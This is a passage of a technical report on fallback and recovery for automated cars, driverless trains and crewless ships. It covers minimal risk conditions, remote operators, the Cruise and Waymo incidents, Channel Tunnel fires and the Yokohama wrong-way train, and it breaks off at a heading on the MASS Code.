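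Real figures for the hazard per minute are hard to find. Automotive Fleet's *Study Links Poor Visibility of Stopped Cars to Collisions* (2021) reports an estimated 566 deaths and 14,371 injuries a year in the United States from 2016 to 2018 in collisions that involved a stopped or disabled vehicle and in which visibility was a factor. The danger is considerable, and making a stopped car easier to see could reduce it. The estimates do not include how long the vehicles had been stopped, so they cannot be used to fill in the table. The hazard probably also changes over time, and the first few seconds in a fast lane may be the worst because the drivers behind do not expect a stopped car.

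The measure also leaves out the risk of moving to the shoulder. In the example, each stop in the lane carries a 1 in 100 chance of a collision and each stop on the shoulder about 1 in 1,700, so moving to the shoulder is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1 in 106 chance of a collision. A car with all its sensors should easily stay below that. A car that has just lost the sensors on the shoulder side might not, so stopping in the lane after a deer strike can be the right decision even though it counts as a failure.

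### When pulling over did the harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

In January 2024, Cruise published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which it had hired to investigate, and of the engineering consultancy Exponent, which had analysed what the taxi did. The taxi had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with its side. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision to reach a minimal risk condition, so it moved off again.

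The better end state for the taxi was the place in the lane where it had already stopped, even though every ranking in this section places the side of the road above the traffic lane, and in most cases that is correct. Under Walker Smith's definitions, the expected condition was also a stop in the lane, because a person under the car is part of the surroundings and rules out the move to the roadside. The taxi could easily have met that condition, but its software had assessed the situation incorrectly. A rule requiring cars to leave the lane whenever they were able to move would also have made the taxi drive toward the roadside.

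California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that responds to collisions, so that a car would remain stationary in situations like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The drawback of the software change is that a car that stays put after a minor bump may block a live lane until somebody comes. The ADS can avoid blocking a lane unnecessarily only if it can distinguish a scraped door from a person under the car. The collision may have damaged its sensors, so a designer has good reason to make the car stay still when the ADS cannot reliably distinguish the two.

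Quinn Emanuel also examined what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise staff had played regulators a video of the collision without telling them that the taxi had dragged the woman, and a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing the video. A company's reporting duties are therefore as important as the fallback requirements for the car.

### What the 2026 UN rules require of the end state

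The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

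UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules should enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. It was still a draft in a treaty notice issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, which gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

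The rules use a new term for the end state of a fallback, "mitigated risk condition". In May 2026, the drafters proposed replacing leftover references to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The new term is arguably more accurate, because a stop can reduce risk without minimising it. Like the older term, it does not specify how much risk may remain.

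The regulation does not specify the stopping place either. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the guidance that accompanies the rules, explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not the process or the end state. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it may also use its hazard lights. The process can vary with the situation and the system's capabilities. Its examples of possible end states include stopping in the lane. The guidance is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules and creates no new obligations.

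Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, so it could have to defend frequent stops in live lanes even though no clause forbids any particular stop. How demanding this is will depend on the authority that assesses the safety case.

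The rules also sort automated features differently from SAE. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software vendor's summary, an "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user who resumes control on request, and an "ADSF-2" feature does not. If the user of an ADSF-1 feature fails to respond, the vehicle must move to a mitigated risk condition by itself. This classification avoids the problem of the disappearing Level 3 because it depends on whether the feature needs a user, so an ADSF-1 feature can stop the car without changing category.

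It does not settle whether both types must reach equally good stopping places. In April 2026, SAE International argued that they must, objecting in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) to draft guidance that suggested a lower standard for ADSF-2 features. Under SAE's proposed text, both types would aim, after leaving the ODD, to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Four days later, other experts recommended deleting a related explanation because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the drafting group had not fully explored how the two types differ in a fallback. They left the matter for the next phase of work.

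SAE took a narrower view of reporting. The regulation requires manufacturers to report an ADS's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the guidance on this requirement, SAE points out that the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. SAE also reads this requirement as not covering conflicts with other road users that arise while the vehicle is trying to reach the condition.

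SAE's reading follows the text, and a manufacturer can hardly report a category of event that nobody has defined. But under that reading, this item covers only whether the car reached the minimal risk condition, not how dangerous the stopping place was or how long the car stayed there. The regulation covers collisions in its separate process for monitoring vehicles in service, so an event like the one in San Francisco should still come to light. A fleet that repeatedly stopped in fast lanes without a collision might have nothing to report under this item.

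## Getting a stopped vehicle moving again: the remote operator

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition still needs someone to get it moving again. The place where it stopped may become less safe, for example if fog comes down or rush-hour traffic builds up. If the car has no driver, this is usually done by a remote operator in a control centre, who has to work out what went wrong largely from the car's own cameras and sensors, some of which may be what failed.

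Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specifications for this step in the EU, German, Swiss or US requirements, or in the main safety standards. They found no guidance at all for cases where the fault persists and somebody has to remove the car from the road.

### Stay, rejoin or limp

In their paper, which deals with privately owned cars, the operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place such as the hard shoulder or the next exit.

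The operator has a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. If it stopped because of a downpour that has since passed, the operator should check at once whether the trip can continue. If a part has failed, the car may still be able to drive slowly to the shoulder, but the remote link could drop on the way, or the car could swerve into the next lane and stop there. Nearby drivers may also not expect a stationary car to pull away. If the car is already on the shoulder, the operator has more time and may decide to leave it there even if it is working, since rejoining fast traffic from a standstill can be riskier than waiting. In towns, moving the car is less urgent because traffic is slower, but the operator should still try to clear the lane.

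To see how such decisions unfold, the researchers drew "scenario trees" for five of their nearly 30 causes, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at yes/no questions until it reaches an end state. Five successive questions can produce 32 branches, so the participants had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

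In most cases, the car could reach its minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, which raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car back in traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system, leaving the operator responsible for a decision that no rule covers.

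The trees are based on structured expert judgement rather than measurement. Their branches have no probabilities, so they show what an operator might face but not how often. The paper's ranking of the options by risk is explicitly illustrative. The eight people involved could also have missed a branch. The trees are still useful for finding gaps in the rules, because that does not require probabilities.

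In the worst case, every option is unacceptable. Suppose a car has lost most of its sensors and stopped in a tunnel lane with no shoulder. Staying there exposes the passengers to fast traffic, and moving means driving almost blind. The operator can only pick the lesser risk, and Kröger and Brettin note that this could cause legal problems. They suggest defining the ODD at the design stage so that the car never enters a place where its manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable state. That would probably exclude a fair number of tunnels, bridges and motorways without shoulders, including many that the car could normally drive through safely.

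### Who may release the car

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Before a stopped vehicle moves again, there must be confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone. This may come from the automated driving system's self-checks "or/and" an operator, so a car can start moving again without human involvement, even after a crash. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to interact with the system before it resumes operation. The table's German, Swiss and ISO entries come from Kröger and Brettin.

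| | Who releases the car | If the ADS cannot move the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The ADS after self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator | A person may drive it, at up to 6 km/h unless it has a driver's seat and a full manual mode |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor", who checks and accepts a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | The supervisor proposes another manoeuvre and deactivates the ADS if necessary |
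| Switzerland | An operator, who checks and accepts a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Only a driver on site may move it |
| ISO 23793-1 | A human, on board or remote | Not specified |

Self-checks let a vehicle restart without waiting for an operator. But they depend on the system correctly identifying what happened, and the software of the Cruise taxi in San Francisco had misclassified its collision. A human who must approve each restart can catch such an error if the camera images show it.

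Under EU rules, the remote operator may not drive the vehicle. They can restart the ADS, confirm a manoeuvre it proposes, or ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using its "remaining performance". Presumably this last option is an exception to the rule that the cause of the stop must be gone, since a car relying on its remaining performance still has the fault.

At 6 km/h a car covers 100 metres a minute, so it takes three minutes to reach a shoulder 300 metres away. With the previous section's illustrative hazard figures, driving there at that speed is safer than waiting 20 minutes in a motorway lane, as long as crawling is less than about six times as dangerous per minute as standing still.

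A person may also move the car by hand-held remote control, but only with the car in sight and no more than 10 metres away. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added a simpler option for cars that park themselves, allowing a driver to end the stop by switching to manual mode and driving off.

### Advising a car and driving it

SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator gives the ADS information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. By these definitions, the EU's remote operator provides only remote assistance.

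If the link drops, an assisted car can be left without a capable driver, much like a remotely driven one, because operators tend to assist in places where the ADS cannot cope. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls an operator, who guides it through. If the link fails halfway, the ADS is the obvious backup, but it was not designed to work there.

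Companies have mostly chosen where to use remote operation by measuring mobile network quality, but no company can guarantee a connection that depends on other people's masts and on how many phones are using them. Brettin and colleagues instead propose allowing remote operation only in conditions where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own if the connection fails, preferably using a system built only for that purpose. The manufacturer lists these conditions. If the car is close to leaving them, the operator hands control back to the ADS, or the car stops while it still can.

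Their main example is a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h:

| Weather | Can the ADS drive? | Can the car stop itself safely without the link? | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Yes | Yes | Allowed, but seldom needed |
| Rain | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Snow | No | No | Not allowed |

The ADS drives in sunshine, and a remote operator takes over when it rains. If the link then drops, the car takes between five and six seconds to stop, braking at 4 m/s² over 62 metres. Throughout that time the on-board system must detect other vehicles and keep to a safe path through the rain, but it does not have to be able to drive the rest of the journey. An authority could permit the car on this road in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and refuse it in winter.

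Under this rule the vehicle always holds the fallback duty during remote operation, so a lost link is an inconvenience the design already allows for. However, remote operation can no longer extend the ODD to wherever the ADS fails. The researchers acknowledge that a car able to stop itself in this way is in effect a Level 4 system, so a manufacturer still has to build one even if it uses a remote operator. The scheme also depends on someone noticing the edge of the ODD in time, which may be hard when rain turns gradually into sleet.

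The paper argues from definitions and reports no road tests. One of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven vehicles and would benefit from not having to prove that its connections are reliable. But the core of the argument does not depend on who makes it. British guidance on remote operation also calls for the vehicle itself to be able to perform the manoeuvre when the link fails. Germany's 2025 ordinance on remote driving also requires a function for the manoeuvre but does not specify in detail how it must work.

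### When many cars stop at once

This assumes one car and one available operator. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion. When officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its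 depots in waves.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the affected area. SFCTA's figure therefore probably counts stops, about two per car.

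People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, or after roughly one stop in 25. SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff at least once spent 53 minutes on hold before they reached a Waymo representative. The mayor texted the company's chief executive the location of a car that was blocking a fire engine.

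A simple queue shows how a control centre that copes well on ordinary days can fail like this. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 vehicles stop at once, 20 operators are on duty and each request takes two minutes. The operators clear ten vehicles a minute, so the last vehicle gets moving after 20 minutes and the average one after 11. If the same 200 requests arrived evenly over an hour, they would keep only about seven operators busy, and 20 would be more than enough. Clearing all 200 simultaneous requests within five minutes would take 100 operators, because each can finish only two in that time.

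The queue gets longer if released cars stop again at the next dark signal. If 15 new requests arrive every minute and the operators can answer 10, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and a car joining the queue then will wait half an hour. The time until someone clears a stopped car then depends mainly on how many other cars have stopped, although the previous section treated it as a property of the stopping place.

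The order in which operators answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an operator spends two minutes helping the blocked car first, neither car can move. Before Waymo published its account, he speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He also doubts that a car should count as Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane until help comes when a human driver would not.

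### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It announced software updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the queue above, removing three-quarters of the requests would leave 50 cars, and the same 20 operators would clear all of them in six minutes. The company also promised better emergency protocols and further training for first responders, but its list of immediate steps did not include more remote staff.

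But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and with fewer of them the car more often decides without human confirmation at the junctions where it used to ask for it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often operators' answers used to correct the car, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

Outside experts wanted more than a software update. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure, and Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, wanted proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also bring down the mobile network, in which case extra operators couldn't help and the cars would have to operate safely without a link.

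On the evening of 31 March 2026, the Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan stopped. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on a website devoted to curiosities, reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside and that some could not open the doors. The EU regulation requires a way for passengers to get out of a stationary car in an emergency. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, the operator must also be able to open powered doors, but a fault that cuts off the whole fleet could make that impossible.

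On 4 July, holiday traffic in San Francisco trapped Waymo's cars until some of their batteries ran flat, and the cars blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote operators cannot move a car with no charge, however quickly they respond or however few requests they receive. The car needs a recovery crew, which has to get through the same traffic jam, so the number of crews limits how quickly cars can be cleared. An operator could avoid this by withdrawing cars while they still have enough charge to leave, but this would end the service when many people want a ride. KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, submitted a letter of inquiry about the July breakdown, although local governments don't control how companies deploy these vehicles.

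## Trains: an automatic stop and a controller who recovers the train

A train that stops on its track is usually safer than a car that stops in a traffic lane, because signalling keeps other trains away from it, while the car relies on other drivers to see it. Railways therefore divide the fallback duty between an automatic protection system, which stops the train, and people, who then get it moving again or get the passengers off.

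### Who deals with a failure at each grade

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, first defined the Grades of Automation (GoA), and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later adopted them in its standard IEC 62290-1, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. The current edition (IEC, 2025) covers urban lines where trains are supervised continuously, from GoA 1 to GoA 4. A separate standard, IEC's *Railway applications*, covers trams that run by sight (GoA 0) and lines where trains are supervised only at intervals.

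| Grade | Who drives | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, under automatic protection | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Automatic system, with a driver in the cab | Driver, who can take over |
| GoA 3 | Automatic system, with an attendant on board | Attendant, with the control centre |
| GoA 4 | Automatic system, with no staff needed on board | Automatic system and control centre |

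At GoA 0, the operator must check that the track switches are in the right position and avoid hitting the train ahead (IEB Media, 2025). From GoA 1 upwards, the protection system can stop the train, and it does so in much the same way at every grade. The higher grades differ mainly in which staff, if any, are on board once the train has stopped. If a door jams, a driver or attendant can walk to it and look. At GoA 4, a controller has to rely on cameras, fault messages and the intercom, or send somebody along the line.

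Controllers watch a GoA 4 line and deal with any train that cannot continue. Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes GoA 4 as driving without human intervention or supervision, but this applies to normal driving.

### How the automatic stop works

The signalling gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a particular point. That point might be a safe distance behind the train ahead, or just before a switch that has not yet locked in position. A computer on the train calculates how fast the train can go and still stop before that point. The braking distance follows the same formula as a car's, plus the distance the train covers before the brakes act.

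Suppose the brakes take 1.5 seconds to act and then slow the train by 1 m/s². From 80 km/h, the train needs 280 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least that far from the end of its authority. With 100 metres left, the highest speed from which it can still stop is about 46 km/h. The computer keeps comparing the train's measured speed with the current limit and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.

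The authority lapses if the signal from the track or the radio stops arriving. Nothing then confirms that the line ahead is clear, so the computer brakes. Emergency brakes are generally held off by an electric current, so a broken wire applies them. Both are fail-safe designs in the sense defined at the start of the report. On the driverless line in Yokohama discussed below, the protection system also brakes if a door is not properly closed or the air pressure drops.

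*ATO operational requirements* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2024) states that automatic train operation (ATO), which drives the train and keeps it to the timetable, is not a safety-critical system. Any safety requirements apply to other systems, such as the European Train Control System, which enforces the movement authority. If the driving software accelerates when it should slow down, the protection system stops the train.

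This is a considerable advantage over a Level 4 car, whose ADS usually has to both drive and perform the fallback. A train's protection system needs the limit, the train's speed and control of the brakes. It doesn't have to choose a stopping place or steer towards it, so it is much easier to test.

### Why stopping works, and who has to end it

When a train stops, the train behind it already has permission to travel only to a point short of the stopped train, so nobody on the second train has to notice the stop. The rails also keep both trains on their paths, even if a train's computer has failed.

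The argument depends on the line being closed to everything else, because a movement authority keeps other trains away but does not keep a lorry off a level crossing. In a paper on Australian rail automation, Milburn and Erskine (2019) point out that GoA 4 metros succeed in segregated environments where little varies, and that main lines and light rail are harder because operators can't easily control what happens around them.

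Stopping the train also solves only the immediate problem. The train still has passengers aboard and blocks the line for every train behind it. The controller has to find out why it stopped, then restart it, have staff drive it, send another train to push it, or evacuate it. The protection system cannot do any of this because it only determines that the train should not be moving.

The controller has limited time before passengers may try to leave the train. STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), a presentation by the French state's safety service for guided transport, begins with a train that has stood in a tunnel for more than 10 or 15 minutes. A passenger who panics or feels faint pulls the handle that unlocks the doors. The operators' association UITP calls it a "spontaneous evacuation" when passengers leave without staff help, and has collected its members'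 experiences of these evacuations on GoA 4 lines.

One evacuation can lead to others. Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix (2025) explain in the Siemens presentation *Évolutions de la gestion de l'évacuation passagers* that before people can walk on the track, the operator has to stop the other trains in the zone and cut the power. Passengers in those trains are then stuck too and may also decide to leave. A controller who restarts the original train after five minutes avoids this sequence, whereas a slow recovery can make a safe stop dangerous.

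### When a burning train should keep moving

Fire is the main case where stopping at once can be the wrong response. In a tunnel, smoke has few ways out, passengers may have to walk a long way, and firefighters may take hours to arrive. A station has platforms, exits and usually better ventilation.

Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel between England and France, has tried both approaches. On 18 November 1996, a freight shuttle carrying lorries, 31 passengers and three crew entered the tunnel from France with a fire on board. Eurotunnel's policy was to drive a burning train through to the other end, so the controllers told the driver to continue to a siding in England. A few minutes later, a cab warning indicated a fault that could derail the train. The driver stopped 19 kilometres into the tunnel, next to a door to the service tunnel. The overhead power failed four seconds later,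 so the train could not move again.

Smoke surrounded the coach and began to get inside. Staff started the emergency ventilation late, and at first its fan blades were set wrongly. Everyone reached the service tunnel or a rescue train, and nobody died. According to IFSEC Global, the official inquiry found that the fire had grown from about 1.5 megawatts before the train entered the tunnel to 10 megawatts.

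The Channel Tunnel Safety Authority's inquiry made 36 recommendations, including one to abandon the drive-through policy, according to *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire* (Ramesh, 1997). The authority also criticised the control centre, where staff had forgotten instructions or applied them late or in the wrong order. It blamed complicated procedures and poor training. Security guards had seen flames before the train entered the tunnel, but five of the first six detectors inside gave only "unconfirmed" alarms, and there was early confusion about how serious the fire was.

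Eurotunnel switched to stopping burning trains and evacuating them. In August 2006, a lorry caught fire on another shuttle. The driver made a controlled stop 20.5 kilometres into the tunnel, and all 34 people reached the service tunnel, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fire on HGV shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2007).

By 2015 the rule had changed again. *Technical investigation report concerning the fire on Eurotunnel freight shuttle 7340* (2016), by the French and British accident investigators BEA-TT and RAIB, describes areas called SAFE stations, two in each running tunnel. Each is about 800 metres long and can spray a fine water mist at the burning part of a train. After a confirmed alarm, a freight shuttle had to continue to the next SAFE station, or out of the tunnel if it had already passed the warning board for the last one. If the passengers' coach was at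 the rear, the driver had to stop as soon as practicable, presumably because a moving train would draw the smoke back over the passengers.

The policy changes are less contradictory than they look. Driving on is better if the train can reach a place where people can fight the fire, but the fire may disable the train on the way. So the operator needs both prepared stopping places along the route and a plan for a train that doesn't reach them.

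The controllers also need to decide quickly. On 17 January 2015, a lorry's aerial came too close to the overhead wire at the tunnel entrance, and an electric arc started a smouldering fire in the lorry's cab. The alarm went off 23 minutes later, as the shuttle was approaching its last SAFE station. For at least another 90 seconds, the shuttle could still have stopped there, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* (2016). The control centre took longer than that to gather the information it needed to decide, and the train stopped beyond the station. The power had failed again, and nobody tried to restore it, although doing so might well have allowed the train to leave the tunnel.

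All 42 people reached the service tunnel uninjured within 15 minutes of the stop. Firefighting began about three and a half hours after the train stopped.

The conditions for restarting a train can matter as much as the decision to stop it. The arc had cut the power and stopped the train just inside the entrance. Three minutes later the power came back and the train set off again. Camera footage suggests that smoke was already building up in the lorry's cab, so an inspection before the restart might have caught the fire, but no rule required one. Eurotunnel now requires a shuttle of this type to stop at the first SAFE station for investigation after such a power failure.

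Metros usually have an easier choice because the next station is close, and a train at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in a minute. Intelligent Transport's *Tunnel Fire Safety* says that trains normally continue to the nearest station or out of the tunnel. According to the fire-engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, trains on automated lines also continue to the next station by default, and passengers evacuate into the tunnel only in cases such as a mechanical failure or a severe fire. Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix write that when a passenger pulls the evacuation handle, the train either runs to the next station or stops on the line, by itself or at the operator's request.

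A burning train can reach the station only if the track ahead is clear. If another train is standing at the platform, the protection system will correctly stop the burning train in the tunnel. The controller then has to move the train at the platform, so even at GoA 4 the safe outcome may depend on a person acting within a minute or two.

### How a train in Yokohama ran backwards

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, has run without staff on its trains since 1994. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a five-car train due to leave the terminus at Shin-Sugita set off in the wrong direction, reached 25 km/h in about eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The buffer's designers had allowed for a collision at up to 10 km/h, and a train has more than six times as much energy at 25 km/h as at 10 km/h.

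There were 25 passengers on board. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) reports 17 injured, 12 of them seriously, meaning they needed more than 30 days of treatment.

The cause was a broken wire. Two wires told the motors which way to run, one for outbound and one for inbound. Vibration had rubbed the outbound wire against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and the wire shorted and broke. The motor controller responded to the two wires as follows:

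| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Run outbound |
| Dead | Live | Run inbound |
| Live | Live | Activate train protection |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the previous direction |

The outbound wire had gone dead during an earlier outbound trip, but the motors kept their direction, so nothing seemed wrong. The train then returned to Shin-Sugita using the inbound wire, which still worked. When the station equipment sent the command to go outbound again, the inbound wire switched off as it should, but the outbound wire did not come on. With neither wire live, the motors kept their inbound direction and drove the train towards the buffer.

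In a fail-safe design, a dead wire should stop the train, but here the motor controller treated it as a signal to carry on as before. Its manufacturer thought that the memory was for recognising which way the wheels were turning during electric braking, and that on ordinary trains another circuit checks the direction before the motors receive power. The controller's specification did not cover an order to accelerate with both wires dead.

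Several other safeguards missed the fault as well:

- The station equipment checked the direction before departure, but it read a different pair of wires, which selected the driving desk. Those were working, so it registered the train as outbound.
- The protection system could detect backward movement, but it took the intended direction from the same two wires that controlled the motors. With both of them dead, it had nothing to compare the movement with.
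- The speed check allowed 40 km/h, and the train never exceeded that. The active antenna was in what should have been the front car. It would have crossed into the stricter section near the buffer only 86 millimetres after the point at which the train hit it.

The designers originally planned to report the state of the motor wires to the station. They changed this in the design reviews because trains sometimes back up slightly to line up with the platform doors, and the direction of the motors would then not have matched the station's command. The change removed a source of false alarms, but the original design would probably have caught the broken wire.

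Six other operators of driverless lines in Japan compared several sources of information about the direction of travel, and their trains did not move if the sources disagreed. That check would have kept the Yokohama train at the platform. The Board's preventive measures cover protecting the wires, preventing wrong-way running and improving how companies design vehicles. The Board found that the operator and the manufacturers had not sufficiently agreed on the basic concept and specifications, or looked hard enough for hazards, before they started designing.

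The protection system has to prevent a collision like this one, because controllers can only deal with the consequences. The two on duty had no warning before the train departed. They learned of the problem when their screens showed an emergency brake and a passenger called to report that the train had run backwards. They then stopped every other train on the line. Station staff boarded the train about three minutes after the collision, and rescuers had brought out all the injured by 20:56, some 40 minutes after it.

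### Driving a stranded train from a distance

Staff can often reach a stopped metro train quickly from the next station, but a driverless freight train on a main line could be an hour's drive from the nearest qualified person. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has therefore included remote driving in R2DATO, its project on automated main-line trains. If the automatic system could no longer drive, a person in a control centre would use cameras and a radio link to bring the train to a station or siding.

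Remote driving arguably suits trains better than cars. A freight train braking from 40 km/h at 0.5 m/s² needs about 123 metres to stop. A half-second delay in the video adds less than 6 metres, or about 5%. A car braking from the same speed at 4 m/s² stops in about 15 metres, so the same delay adds more than a third to its stopping distance. If the link fails, the train can brake to a stop on protected track without finding a shoulder.

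Speed is the main limitation. With the delay and another 1.5 seconds for the operator to react, this train needs almost 150 metres to stop, so the operator must be able to see at least that far. At 100 km/h it would need over 800 metres, which a camera may not cover in the dark or on a curve. A remote driver without other means of detecting obstacles would therefore have to go slowly. This hardly matters for a five-kilometre trip to a siding, which takes seven and a half minutes at 40 km/h, compared with an hour's wait for a driver.

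Poor information about the train's condition is harder to overcome. In 2021 an earthquake in Japan derailed an automatic rubber-tyred train. About ten minutes later, a controller switched the power back on to move it to a nearby station by remote control. An electrical fault threw sparks, and smoke came from under the floor. Moving that train would have been wrong even with a perfect link and perfect controls. Before driving a train remotely, a controller needs evidence that it is fit to move, and sometimes only a person on site can provide that.

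### Rail's answers to the five questions

Because railways separate stopping a train from recovering it, each question has two answers:

| | The stop | The recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Excess speed, a lost signal or a detected fault | A stopped train, or an alarm on a moving one |
| Who must act? | The protection system | The driver, the attendant or the control centre, depending on the grade |
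| How long do they have? | A second or two before the brakes must act | Often 10 to 15 minutes before passengers may try to leave, but sometimes under two minutes in a fire |
| What end state counts? | A standstill on track closed to other trains | A train fit to run again, or passengers in a safe place |
| Who may release the train? | The protection system can permit movement but cannot judge every hazard | Usually the controller, with the driver or attendant if there is one |

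## Ships: several fallback states and a master ashore

A stopped train stays where it is, but a ship with its engine off drifts with the wind and current, possibly into shallow water or the path of other ships. Holding its position takes power, which may be what has failed. No single end state suits a ship everywhere, so designers of crewless ships have to prepare several and work out when each applies.

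### Where a ship can wait

Even stopping takes a long distance. The manoeuvring standards of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop with the engine at full astern, which is 1.8 kilometres for a ship 120 metres long. What the ship can do next depends on its equipment and on the water around it:

| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
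|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Power, a reliable position fix and usually side thrusters | The power fails, or the wind or current is too strong for the thrusters |
| Anchor | Low speed, moderate depth and a seabed that holds | Deep water, bare rock, undersea cables or no room to swing |
| Slow down | A working engine and rudder | The ship becomes too slow to steer or to resist a cross-current |
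| Continue to a waiting area | Engine, steering, sensors and navigation software | Any of these fails on the way |
| Hand over to the remote centre or crew | A working link or people on board, and time | The link is down, the ship is empty, or harm comes too soon |

Slowing down in a narrow channel can increase the danger. To stay on its line in a one-knot cross-current, a ship has to point about 7 degrees into the current at 8 knots and 30 degrees at 2 knots. A ship 120 metres long and 18 metres wide then takes up about 33 metres of the channel's width at 8 knots and about 76 metres at 2 knots. Below one knot, it cannot stay on its line.

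Anchoring also takes up space. With 90 metres of chain out, the same ship can swing around its anchor in a circle with a radius of up to 210 metres, enough to block many fairways when the tide turns. Under the international collision regulations (COLREG), ships must avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow.

In June 2021, the team ashore turned the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre crewless research vessel, back to Plymouth, England, because of a mechanical fault a few days into its first attempt to cross the Atlantic. On the second attempt, in 2022, the team diverted it to the Azores and later to Halifax, Canada, for repairs. Because people ashore made these decisions and the ship had plenty of open water to manoeuvre in, the voyages provide little evidence about what would happen if a ship lost its link to shore in a busy channel.

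In open water, even drifting can be acceptable for a while. A ship drifting at half a metre per second covers 43 kilometres in a day and may still be far from land. In a fairway, the same drift can run it aground within minutes.

### What the MASS Code means by a fallback state

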